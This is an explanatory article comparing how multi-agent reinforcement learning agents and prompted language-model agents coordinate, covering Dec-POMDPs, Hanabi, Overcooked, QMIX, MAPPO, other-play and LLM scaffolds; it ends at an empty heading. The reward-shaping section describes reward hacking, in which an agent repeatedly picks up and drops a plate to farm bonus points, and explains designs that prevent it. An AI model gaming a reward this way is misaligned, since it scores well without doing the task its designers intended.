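# Coordination by Prompted Language-Model Agents and by Agents Trained with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

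## What are the two kinds of agent, and what counts as coordination?

Multi-agent coordination is the study of how several decision-making programs can act well together. The programs may steer robots around one warehouse, drive cars that meet at a narrow passage, or play on the same side of a game. Researchers now build them in two ways. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents attempt a task repeatedly and adjust their behaviour to raise a numerical reward. An agent trained this way is a *MARL agent*. A large language model (LLM) is a network that has learned from enormous quantities of text to continue a piece of writing. A *prompted LLM agent* is an LLM that receives a written description of the task and answers with an action, with no change to its weights on that task.

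Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, take coordination to mean dependence between activities and sort cases by the time between the linked actions. In their survival game, ALEM, two agents may have to strike the same target on the same step, one may start a mining job that another has to finish within a short window, or one may gather wood for a pickaxe that lets a teammate dig stone much later. By this definition, a team can score well with little coordination if its members are simply good at separate jobs. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, raised this possibility about the video game Dota, where the AI's individual ability may explain why mixed teams of humans and AI had performed well.

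### A small example and the formal model

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with Cat & Dog, a toy game in which two players, Alice and Bob, are separated by a wall. Alice sees a cat or a dog and makes one move. She can bail out, which ends the game with 1 point, or remove the wall, which deducts 5 points. She can also switch on a lamp on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which affects the score. Bob then sees whether the lamp is on, and he also sees the animal if the wall is gone. He can name the animal, which scores 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong, or bail out for half a point. Alice and Bob share a single score.

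Alice and Bob are *agents*. An *observation* is what each agent sees, a *reward* is the points that follow a move, and the *return* is the total over the game. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn what it has observed into an action.

Suppose Alice lights the lamp for a cat and Bob reads it that way. They score 10 every time. Lighting it for a dog would work equally well. A rule like this is a *convention*, meaning that it is arbitrary and helps only if all partners follow it. If Alice follows one convention and Bob the other, every guess is wrong and they score −10. Two strangers who each pick a convention by coin toss average ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Removing the wall gives a score of −5 + 10 = 5 with any partner who then names the visible animal.

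The standard mathematical form for such problems is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by nine components:

- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, here Alice and Bob.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states. A state is the full situation: which animal, lamp on or off, wall up or down.
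- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. A joint action $\mathbf{a}$ contains one action per agent.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities.
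- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps in a game (at most two in Cat & Dog), and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less.

Since no agent sees the whole state, each has to work from its history $h_i$, the record of its own observations and actions so far. A *local policy* $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after each history. The team's *joint policy* is the product of the local ones,

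$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

and the product expresses the fact that the agents choose separately, each on its own information. The goal is the joint policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$.

Finding that policy is hard. Even Cat & Dog allows 1,296 joint policies without randomness. Alice has four actions for each of two animals, which makes 16 policies, and Bob has three actions for each of four things he might see, which makes 81. Amato works out the count for four agents with four actions each, five possible observations and a history of ten steps, and the result has more than 23 million digits.

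### One reward or several

A *Markov game*, or stochastic game, gives each agent $i$ its own reward function $R^i$. A Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all the reward functions are identical and agents see only part of the state. ALEM belongs to the general class because, by default, only the agents that take part in a joint feat receive its bonus.

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *pure coordination* for settings where all parties gain by aligning their strategies and no interests conflict. Every Dec-POMDP fits that description. A *social dilemma* does not, because each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do. Suppose two agents can each put 2 points into a pot, which then grows by half and is split equally. If both contribute, each gains 1 point. If only one contributes, it loses half a point and its partner gains 1.5. Whatever the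 partner does, an agent ends up half a point better off by keeping its points, so two selfish agents contribute nothing and gain nothing.

Alice and Bob lose their 10 points because at least one of them has misjudged the other. In the dilemma, however, both agents can predict each other perfectly and still end with nothing. Some of ALEM's tasks fall between these two cases. They are assurance games, in which an agent can take a safe payoff alone or try for a larger one that it gets only if its partner tries too.

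### Where each kind of agent gets its policy

A MARL agent usually starts as a network with random weights and learns to cooperate from the task's reward. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, attribute a prompted LLM agent's behaviour to knowledge the model acquired in pretraining, which prompts, memory and tools then direct. A fact placed in the prompt affects the current session but does not change the model's weights. This is *in-context learning*, and under the definition Hayler and colleagues use, it is the only learning an LLM agent does on the task.

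They also separate two forms of LLM agent. A *text agent* receives the rules of the game, its role and a description of its history, and returns one action; at the next step it receives an updated history and returns another. A *code agent* receives the rules once and returns a program that specifies the behaviour of all the players and then plays without further help from the model. A reader can inspect the code agent's policy line by line. The text agent's policy is not written out, so Hayler and colleagues had to estimate it by giving a model the same situation 100 times and counting the answers.

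| | MARL agent | Text agent | Code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cooperative skill | Reward on this task | Pretraining and prompt | Pretraining and prompt |
| Input during play | Observations as numbers or pixels | Rules, role and history in words | Observations, read by the program |
| Fixed at test time | Network weights | Model weights and the rules in the prompt | The program |
| Cost before the first game | Millions to billions of practice steps | None on this task | One request to write the program |
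| Cost of one decision | One pass through a small network | One call to a language model | A short run of ordinary code |

Training a MARL agent can take a great deal of computation. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained one agent on the card game Hanabi for 100 million turns, which took about seven days on a single graphics processor. They trained another for 20 billion turns, which took an estimated 100 years of processor time, though they thought the estimate too high. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) reports training for 500 million steps on the cooking game Overcooked. Faster simulators have since shortened training, and Tessera and colleagues say a billion steps in ALEM take under two days on one graphics processor. Once trained, an agent needs little computation to make each decision. The 100-million-turn Hanabi agent is a network with two hidden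 layers of 512 units, much smaller than any language model.

Text agents, by contrast, can play immediately, but each move requires a call to a large model, which often writes out long reasoning before it answers. This makes experiments slow and expensive. Tessera and colleagues ran 20 games per difficulty level with freely downloadable models and only 10 with commercial ones. When Hayler and colleagues searched automatically for better instructions, they used code agents because text agents would have raised the cost and running time about a hundredfold. Small samples are therefore common in results on LLM agents, and small differences between such agents deserve some suspicion.

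A MARL agent or a text agent with fixed weights can still respond to what its partner has just done, because its policy takes the history as input. But Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that MARL methods also tend to hold much else constant between training and use: the number of agents, the reward structure, what each agent can observe, and the partners' policies.

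Today's language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, commonly on human preferences between single responses. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) describes training several models together as a more recent development. The two kinds of agent therefore differ in what they were rewarded for. Agents trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning were rewarded for succeeding at a specific task with specific partners, while prompted language models were rewarded for giving good answers in general.

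### Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the evidence comes from two games. One is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player chooses a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand, which uses one of eight shared information tokens. Discarding a card restores one token. A played card is added to its stack if it is the next one needed; otherwise, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores one point per card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses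 its third life scores zero.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify all 25 useful cards by colour and rank. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. Suppose a player points out a partner's one red card when the red stack is still empty. The hint doesn't give the card's rank, but the partner can infer that the card is probably playable, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. Reasoning about what someone else knows, believes or intends is called *theory of mind*, and it is the main reason researchers chose the game.

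Average Hanabi scores are not always comparable across studies, because scoring rules and game sizes differ. Much early research credited a team that lost its last life with the cards it had already played, instead of giving it a score of zero. Hayler and colleagues note that a recent benchmark of language models also departs from the zero rule. Their own study uses a reduced game with three colours, three ranks and a single life, where the maximum score is 9.

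Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. The cooks place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with the tile in front, for instance to pick up an onion. The games they score last 400 steps, and a score of 200 means the team served ten soups in that time.

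The five Overcooked kitchens pose different coordination problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to a different part of the job. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must travel around a loop without blocking one another, and in Forced Coordination, neither can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit rewards the less obvious strategy of passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

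In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen. As Amato observes, neither has any private information, so the game tests movement and the division of labour much more than inference about what a partner knows. Scores also vary with the set-up. *Controllable Complementarity*, for example, counts 1 point per soup and lets games run for 1,000 steps.

### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

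*Self-play* means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. *Cross-play* means testing together agents that different people, or separate training runs, have produced independently. For two agents $i$ and $j$ in a two-player game, Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score as

$$J(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_j^1, \pi_i^2)\big]}{2},$$

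where the superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two roles. Each agent takes each role once, and the formula averages the results. If $i$ lights the lamp for cats and $j$ lights it for dogs, each scores 10 in self-play and the pair scores −10 in cross-play. The *self-play/cross-play gap*, the points a team loses when independently made partners replace familiar ones, is 20. Two agents that always remove the wall score 5 either way and have no gap.

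*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of doing well with an independently made partner at the first meeting, without having agreed on how to play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduce it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they earn the lever's value only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that practises with itself settles on one of the 1-point levers and scores 1 in training. A stranger can't know which of the nine it chose, so they have a one-in-nine chance of matching and an expected score of about 0.11. Only the 0.9 lever stands out from the rest, and two agents that choose it for that reason earn 0.9.

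In zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues define it, designers may agree in advance on a general method for producing agents, but not on a strategy for any particular game, and they don't know which games will come up. The agents' policies cannot change after they meet. In the related problem of *ad-hoc teamwork*, an agent joins arbitrary partners and may learn their habits as they work together. The ad-hoc test that Bard and colleagues propose for Hanabi even lets an agent first watch ten games among its future teammates, so its scores and zero-shot scores measure slightly different abilities.

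These terms need some interpretation when applied to language models. Hayler and colleagues treat one program from a code agent as the counterpart of one MARL training run, so two programs count as independent even if the same model wrote both. A text agent has no training run on the game, so for text agents they use "self-play" to mean two instances of one model with the same prompt and different roles. These instances share weights but have never practised the game together, and they can still choose incompatible conventions. In contrast, a MARL agent's self-play score comes from partners that adapted to each other over millions of games.

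## How do agents learn to coordinate from a reward?

An untrained MARL agent plays more or less at random. In each round of training, the agents play, and the training program records their observations, actions and rewards, then adjusts their weights to make moves with high returns more likely.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes one such loop in full. At each step, every agent adds its latest observation to its history. It usually takes the action its network rates highest, but with a small probability it picks one at random so that it can discover better actions. The simulator returns a reward and the next state. When the game ends, the program stores it, draws a random batch of past games and uses them to correct the network's ratings.

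The ratings are *Q-values*. $Q(h,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ after history $h$ and following the policy from then on. For each recorded move, the program computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a'),$$

which is the reward for that move plus the estimated value of the best next action. It then changes the weights to reduce $(y - Q(h,a))^2$. Suppose Alice removes the wall in Cat & Dog, which costs the team 5 points. If the network already values Bob's best reply at 10, the target for Alice's move, without discounting, is −5 + 10 = 5. Over many games, such updates carry the value of a late reward back to the moves that made it possible.

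### What is harder about a team

Each agent can run this loop alone and treat its partners as part of the environment, a method called independent Q-learning. But the partners are learning too. Suppose Alice lights the lamp for cats and Bob happens to guess "cat" whenever he sees it lit. Alice's estimate of the value of lighting it rises. Then an update to Bob's network makes him guess "dog", and her estimate is wrong even though the rules of the game haven't changed. Because of this *non-stationarity*, independent Q-learning isn't guaranteed to settle on a policy, even with unlimited exploration. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that it often does surprisingly well in practice.

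A shared reward also creates the problem of *credit assignment*. When one cook serves a soup in Overcooked, both cooks receive the reward, even if the other has been walking into a wall. An update that favours whatever actions came before a reward will also make the second cook more likely to walk into the wall again.

One remedy is to estimate how much the result depended on a particular agent's choice. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes how the algorithm COMA does this. For each agent $i$ it computes an *advantage*,

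$$A_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(\mathbf{h}, a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The sum is the average value the team would have had if agent $i$ had drawn its action again from its own policy while everyone else did the same as before. Suppose one step remains and the second cook is standing at the serving area with a soup. If that cook serves it, the team earns 20 whatever the first cook does, so the first cook's advantage is 20 − 20 = 0. If the second cook's policy would have served only half the time, its advantage is 20 − 10 = 10, and the update strengthens its choice alone.

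### Central training, separate play

COMA's updates require the observations and actions of all the agents, which no single agent has during a game but a simulator can provide. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* uses this information to compute the updates, while in play each agent acts only on its own history. In Cat & Dog, for example, the training program can use the animal's identity even when Bob can't see the animal. Hu and colleagues, in their survey of the assumptions behind MARL, call this training method the dominant approach to cooperative tasks. Amato notes that nobody has defined it formally, and he includes under the term any method that uses information in training that the agents lack in play.

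Many programs also have all the agents share one network, with each agent's identity number in the input so that they can still take different roles. This speeds up learning, and it means that each agent learns alongside copies of itself.

### QMIX

One family of methods learns a single value $Q_{tot}$ for the whole team's joint action and builds it out of individual values $Q_i$. The team's reward trains $Q_{tot}$, and each agent uses only its own $Q_i$ when it plays. For this to work, the best joint action must be the one in which every agent takes its own highest-rated action:

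$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

An early method, value decomposition networks (VDN), satisfies this condition by adding the individual values up. QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues propose, allows any combination that meets a looser *monotonicity condition*:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

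Raising one agent's value must never lower the team's value, $Q_{tot}$. Starting from any joint action, we can therefore switch each agent in turn to its highest-valued action without lowering $Q_{tot}$. This always leads to the same joint action, so no other joint action can have a higher $Q_{tot}$.

A small *mixing network* with non-negative weights combines the agents' individual values into $Q_{tot}$. A second network sets those weights from the full state of the game. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared error of $Q_{tot}$, and each agent's share of the correction depends on how strongly its value affected the total. The agents no longer need the mixing network after training.

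Rashid and colleagues show the benefit of the extra freedom with a two-step game. First, one agent chooses between two rooms. In the safe room, the team earns 7 whatever it does. In the other, each agent picks A or B, and the team earns 0 if both pick A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both pick B. An agent that switches from A to B therefore gains the team 1 point if its partner picks A and 7 if its partner picks B. A sum can't represent this, because in a sum each agent's switch adds the same amount whatever its partner picks. In the best additive approximation, the 8-point outcome has a value of 6.5. VDN learned a value of 6.51, so it chose the safe room and earned 7. QMIX learned the correct value and earned 8.

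If the payoff for A and A rises from 0 to 2, an agent should play A when its partner plays A and B when its partner plays B, so no single ranking of its own actions is right in both cases. QMIX can't represent these payoffs accurately. It still picks the 8-point outcome in this example, but Rashid and colleagues cite later work in which the restriction kept QMIX from learning the best policy. This limitation matters for coordination in particular because any task that requires matching a partner's simultaneous choice has this structure.

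### MAPPO

The other main family trains two networks. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* predicts the return from the current situation. If a move turns out better than the critic predicted, its advantage is positive and the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. A simple estimate of the advantage is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the critic's prediction.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, adapt proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular single-agent method, to teams and call the result MAPPO. Its critic can use information that the actor lacks, such as a player's own cards in Hanabi. Agents use the critic only during training, so they don't need that information later. Amato cautions that a critic should also receive the agents' histories, because using the true state alone can bias the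 updates.

The actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)}{\pi_{old}(a_i \mid o_i)},$$

together with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. Here $o_i$ is the agent's observation, and the ratio $\rho_i$ compares the new probability of the action with the old one. Suppose a good action had probability 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.6, so there is no incentive to move further in one round of updates.

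Yu and colleagues suspect that such small steps help teams because they make each agent's partners change more slowly. Their tests fit this explanation. Values of $\epsilon$ of 0.2 or more often led to worse final play, and 0.05 gave slower but steadier learning. But they did not measure how much the partners changed, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

Both research teams tested their methods on small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, QMIX did best overall and COMA did worse than even independent Q-learning. They took this as evidence that methods that reuse old games learn more efficiently than methods like COMA, which learn only from new ones. MAPPO also learns only from new games, but it matched or beat QMIX on most maps with the same amount of play. On one hard map, it won 88% of battles, while QMIX won 9%.

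It is less clear how much the central critic contributes. On most StarCraft maps, MAPPO did about as well as a version whose critic received only the agent's own observations. The two versions also tied in two-player Hanabi, but the central critic had a clear advantage in the five-player game.

### Shaped rewards

All these methods need a reward to learn from, and in Overcooked the first reward comes late. A soup takes at least nine "interact" actions: three to pick up onions, three to put them in the pot, and one each to take a dish, fill it and serve it. The cooks must also walk between these places and wait for the soup to cook. Two cooks moving at random will almost never finish, and until they do, they get no reward that distinguishes useful actions from useless ones. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports that PPO could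 not learn the Forced Coordination kitchen within a million steps from the delivery reward alone.

Designers therefore add a *shaped reward*, meaning extra points for intermediate steps. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) lists a common set for Overcooked: 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a plate and 5 for picking up a finished soup. With three ingredients to a soup, the bonuses come to 17 points, nearly as much as the 20 for delivery. For a related cooking game, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) writes agent $i$'s reward at time $t$ as

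$$r_i^t = r_{sparse}^t + \eta_t\, r_{dense,i}^t.$$

Both agents receive the delivery reward $r_{sparse}$, but only the agent that took the step receives the bonus $r_{dense,i}$, which also makes credit assignment easier.

A bonus can reward the wrong behavior. If a rule gave 3 points for every plate pickup, a cook could put a plate on the counter and pick it up again every two steps. Over a 400-step game, this would earn about 600 points, as much as 30 soups. Under the set of bonuses in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a pickup counts as useful only if no plate is on the counter and the players hold fewer plates than there are soups cooking or ready.

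Another precaution is to lower the coefficient $\eta_t$ towards zero during training, so that by the end only deliveries earn reward. *CooT* (2025) fades the bonuses out gradually because a policy tuned to them can do badly when they disappear.

*Potential-based shaping* removes the incentive to farm altogether. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the change in potential as the bonus:

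$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose holding a plate has a potential of 3 and there is no discounting. Picking the plate up pays 3 points, and putting it down costs 3, so the loop earns nothing. Over a whole game of $\mathcal{H}$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^{\mathcal{H}}\Phi(s_{\mathcal{H}}) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero whenever a game ends, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. This requires the potential to depend only on the state and the bonus to use the same discount factor as the task. The usual Overcooked bonuses don't meet these requirements, because they reward picking up a plate and deduct nothing for putting it down.

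Even then, the guarantee covers only which policy is best. If several policies are equally good, shaping can still influence which one the agents learn, and agents trained with different shaping may coordinate poorly. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, tested agents with partners trained on the same deliveries but with different bonuses. In one kitchen, an existing method for coordinating with unfamiliar partners scored 20.6, while a group of ten agents, each trained with a different set of bonuses and voting on every action, scored 131.4. A similar group trained on a single set scored 67.4, so much of the gain came from voting, but varying the bonuses nearly doubled the score.

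### Why self-play breeds private conventions

Agents can become incompatible even without different bonuses. In the lever game described earlier, nine levers pay 1 point, the tenth pays 0.9, and two players earn the payoff only if they choose the same one. Self-play maximizes $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, and the players can reach the maximum by both choosing any one of the nine 1-point levers.

The lever that agents settle on depends on random differences in their starting weights. If a partner pulls lever $k$ with probability $q_k$, pulling the same lever earns its payoff times $q_k$ on average. Suppose a new network pulls lever 4 with probability 0.12 and every other lever with probability a little less than 0.1. Lever 4 is then the best choice. Both copies of the network shift towards it, which raises its average payoff further, until they pull it every time. A second run with different starting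 weights may settle on lever 7 in the same way.

Each run scores 1 in self-play. Two independent runs that are equally likely to end on any of the nine levers match one time in nine, so their expected cross-play score is 1/9, or about 0.11, which is about 0.89 below their self-play score. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with 30 random seeds. Their Hanabi agents developed equally arbitrary conventions. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its independently trained partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

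### Other-play

*Other-play*, the remedy Hu and colleagues propose, makes such conventions fail during training. It uses the game's *symmetries*, the ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. In Hanabi, any reshuffling of the five colours is one. If $\Phi$ now stands for the set of symmetries, other-play looks for

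$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\ J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the program relabels the game separately for each player. One player's red cards may be the other's blue ones, so a rule such as "blue means play your first card" stops working.

Consider an agent that pulls some 1-point lever with probability $p$ and the 0.9 lever otherwise. When both players choose from the nine, the random relabelling leaves them a one-in-nine chance of matching, whatever their favourites. The expected score is

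$$\tfrac{1}{9}\,p^2 + 0.9\,(1-p)^2.$$

This is 0.11 at $p = 1$ and reaches its maximum, 0.9, at $p = 0$. Agents trained with other-play therefore always choose the 0.9 lever and score 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play. That is 0.1 less than self-play agents score with the partners they trained with.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. This result assumes that the designers have agreed on the method and know the symmetries, which the algorithm needs as an input. Other-play can also produce conventions that relabelling doesn't change. In one Hanabi run with other-play, the agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". An unfamiliar partner wouldn't know this rule, even though it stays the same when the colours are shuffled.

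The practical benefit of other-play is also less certain than the lever game suggests. Hu and colleagues found that it greatly raised Hanabi cross-play scores. But in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), Yu, Qiu and colleagues found lower scores when they added other-play to three training methods, for example 11.4 instead of 14.1. The drops were only one to three times the reported standard errors. The set-ups also differed. Hu and colleagues varied the network design as well as the random seed between runs, so their self-play agents had more ways to diverge.

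### Off-belief learning

Other-play changes the partner's labels. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, instead fix how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. The agent assumes that a known policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts completely at random, chose every move so far. It also assumes that everyone will play the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of an action is then

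$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid h_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(h_i)}\big[\,r + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\,\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the full history of the game, including what agent $i$ couldn't see, and $\tau'$ is that history after the next move. The belief $B_{\pi_0}(h_i)$ gives the probability of each full history on the assumption that $\pi_0$ produced it.

In Cat & Dog, an Alice who acts at random is as likely to light the lamp for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the lamp. Guessing would earn him 0 on average, so he bails out for 0.5. Using the lamp is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, and bailing out herself is worth 1. She removes the wall instead, which is worth 5 because she expects Bob to name an animal he can see. In ten independent runs, off-belief learning reached this solution and scored 5 with every partner. Self-play agents scored 10 in about half of their pairings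 and −10 in the rest.

Treating the past and the future differently is essential here. An older approach, cognitive hierarchies, trains the first level to respond to a partner who acts randomly throughout. If Alice removed the wall, this random Bob would pick one of his three options by chance and earn about 0.17 on average. Her move would be worth roughly −4.8, so she bails out for 1 point instead.

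Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of actions, off-belief learning has exactly one solution. Independent runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, $\pi_1$, without anyone listing the symmetries. This policy is *grounded*, meaning that it uses what a move reveals under the rules but not what the partner's decision to make it might imply. A designer can then repeat the process with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_0$. The resulting level-2 agent assumes that its partner plays sensibly, so if the partner passes up an apparently good move, the agent infers that the partner knows something. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses five such levels to study conventions.

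The grounded policy misses points that a convention could have earned, 5 of a possible 10 in Cat & Dog and about 3 of 25 in Hanabi. Higher levels recover most of the loss in Hanabi, but they are harder to train consistently. In the toy game, small errors grew from level to level and separate runs began to diverge.

The uniqueness result also applies only when players take turns. If they move at the same time in a one-step game, there are no past moves to interpret and the method reduces to self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest placing simultaneous moves in an artificial order and hiding the first from the second player. This restores a unique solution, but not necessarily a good one. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random. Each of the nine 1-point levers would then have an expected value of 0.1, against 0.09 for the 0.9-point lever, so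 the second player would choose randomly among the nine. The first player could match that choice at most one time in nine, so self-play and cross-play would both score about 0.11, while other-play earns 0.9.

Agents trained with off-belief learning also don't adapt to a partner during a game. Hu and colleagues observe that people often adjust to each other and establish new conventions as they play, whereas these agents keep interpreting moves using the beliefs fixed in training.

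## How do language-model agents coordinate from a prompt?

A prompted LLM agent relies on its pretraining, the written task and a *scaffold*, which is the set of prompts, memory and checking steps that a designer builds around the model. Bădică and colleagues list the usual parts. A profile gives the agent its role. Memory holds earlier events, either in the prompt or in an outside store that the scaffold can search. Planning breaks the task into steps, and actions carry out the plan, sometimes through tools such as a web search. Communication links the agent to its partners. At each step, the scaffold has to put all the information the agent needs back into the prompt.

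### One decision, step by step

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, print a complete prompt from a game they designed, so readers can follow one decision through the scaffold. Ten agents work for an imaginary company. Each agent holds some pieces of information, such as one quarter's sales figures, and has two tasks at a time. Each task requires four pieces. Agents can ask each other for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. The sample prompt is for agent 4 in round 12 of 20.

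Agent 4's prompt opens with the task description: the agent's name, the round, and the goal of maximising the revenue of the whole system in cooperation with the other agents. It then describes the current situation, including every agent's revenue so far, agent 4's two tasks, the pieces it holds and a directory of who holds what. The memory section follows, with past messages, a log of requests and transfers, and the notes that agent 4 wrote to itself in earlier rounds. In the latest note, agent 4 wrote that it still lacks the market data for Region 5 and that agent 5, which has the data, no longer responds.

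The model then writes out its reasoning. The directory lists agents 2, 5 and 10 as holding the Region 5 data. Agent 4 has asked agent 5 three times and agent 10 twice, but never agent 2. Agent 3 is looking for the Region 12 data, which agent 4 holds. A good turn would therefore include a request to agent 2 and a transfer to agent 3.

Some scaffolds add a theory-of-mind step before the agent chooses an action. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the agent fills in four fields in a single reply. The agent restates what it observes, compares its earlier predictions about its partners with what they did, predicts their next actions, and chooses the best response to those actions. The model writes the fields in order, so its prediction is already in the text when it chooses the action.

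A system can check an agent's action before it takes effect. Hayler and colleagues tested an instruction to reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, such as lighting the lamp for cats. Other checks are ordinary program rules. In simulated group food orders, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This rescued more failed orders than running them again did.

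Finally, the scaffold has to turn the reply into a legal action. Agents in Yadav and colleagues' game return a structured list of commands with the exact name of each recipient and piece. Yuan and colleagues have the agent write a plan and then copy one action word for word from a list of legal ones, because agents that wrote the action directly sometimes chose an illegal one. Their program repairs common formatting errors, such as missing quotation marks. If it still can't read the reply, the agent waits for that step, which can also waste its partner's move.

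### What takes the place of reward

A prompted agent has no reward to shape its policy, so it gets its goal from the instruction. The instruction usually describes a good outcome, such as high revenue for the group, and the model has to work out which actions lead to it. Norms learned in pretraining fill some of the gaps, since human writing often shows people answering colleagues, taking turns and sharing out work, though it also often shows them haggling. In the sample prompt, agent 7 urgently needs a piece that agent 4 holds, and agent 4 asks what it will get in return, even though sending the piece costs nothing.

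A designer can divide the work before the task starts by giving each agent a fixed role, such as planner, executor or verifier. But as Yuan and colleagues point out, the best division may change during the task, and fixed roles can't change with it.

Messages let agents divide the work as they go and combine what they know. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) reports that current agents don't do this reliably when each holds part of the information. A lightweight alternative is for agents to exchange only their proposed actions. The paper suggests that agents also need to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret that of others. For example, if one agent proposes "cat" after a clear view and another guesses "dog", their proposals shouldn't carry equal weight.

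### Does an instruction to cooperate work as a reward?

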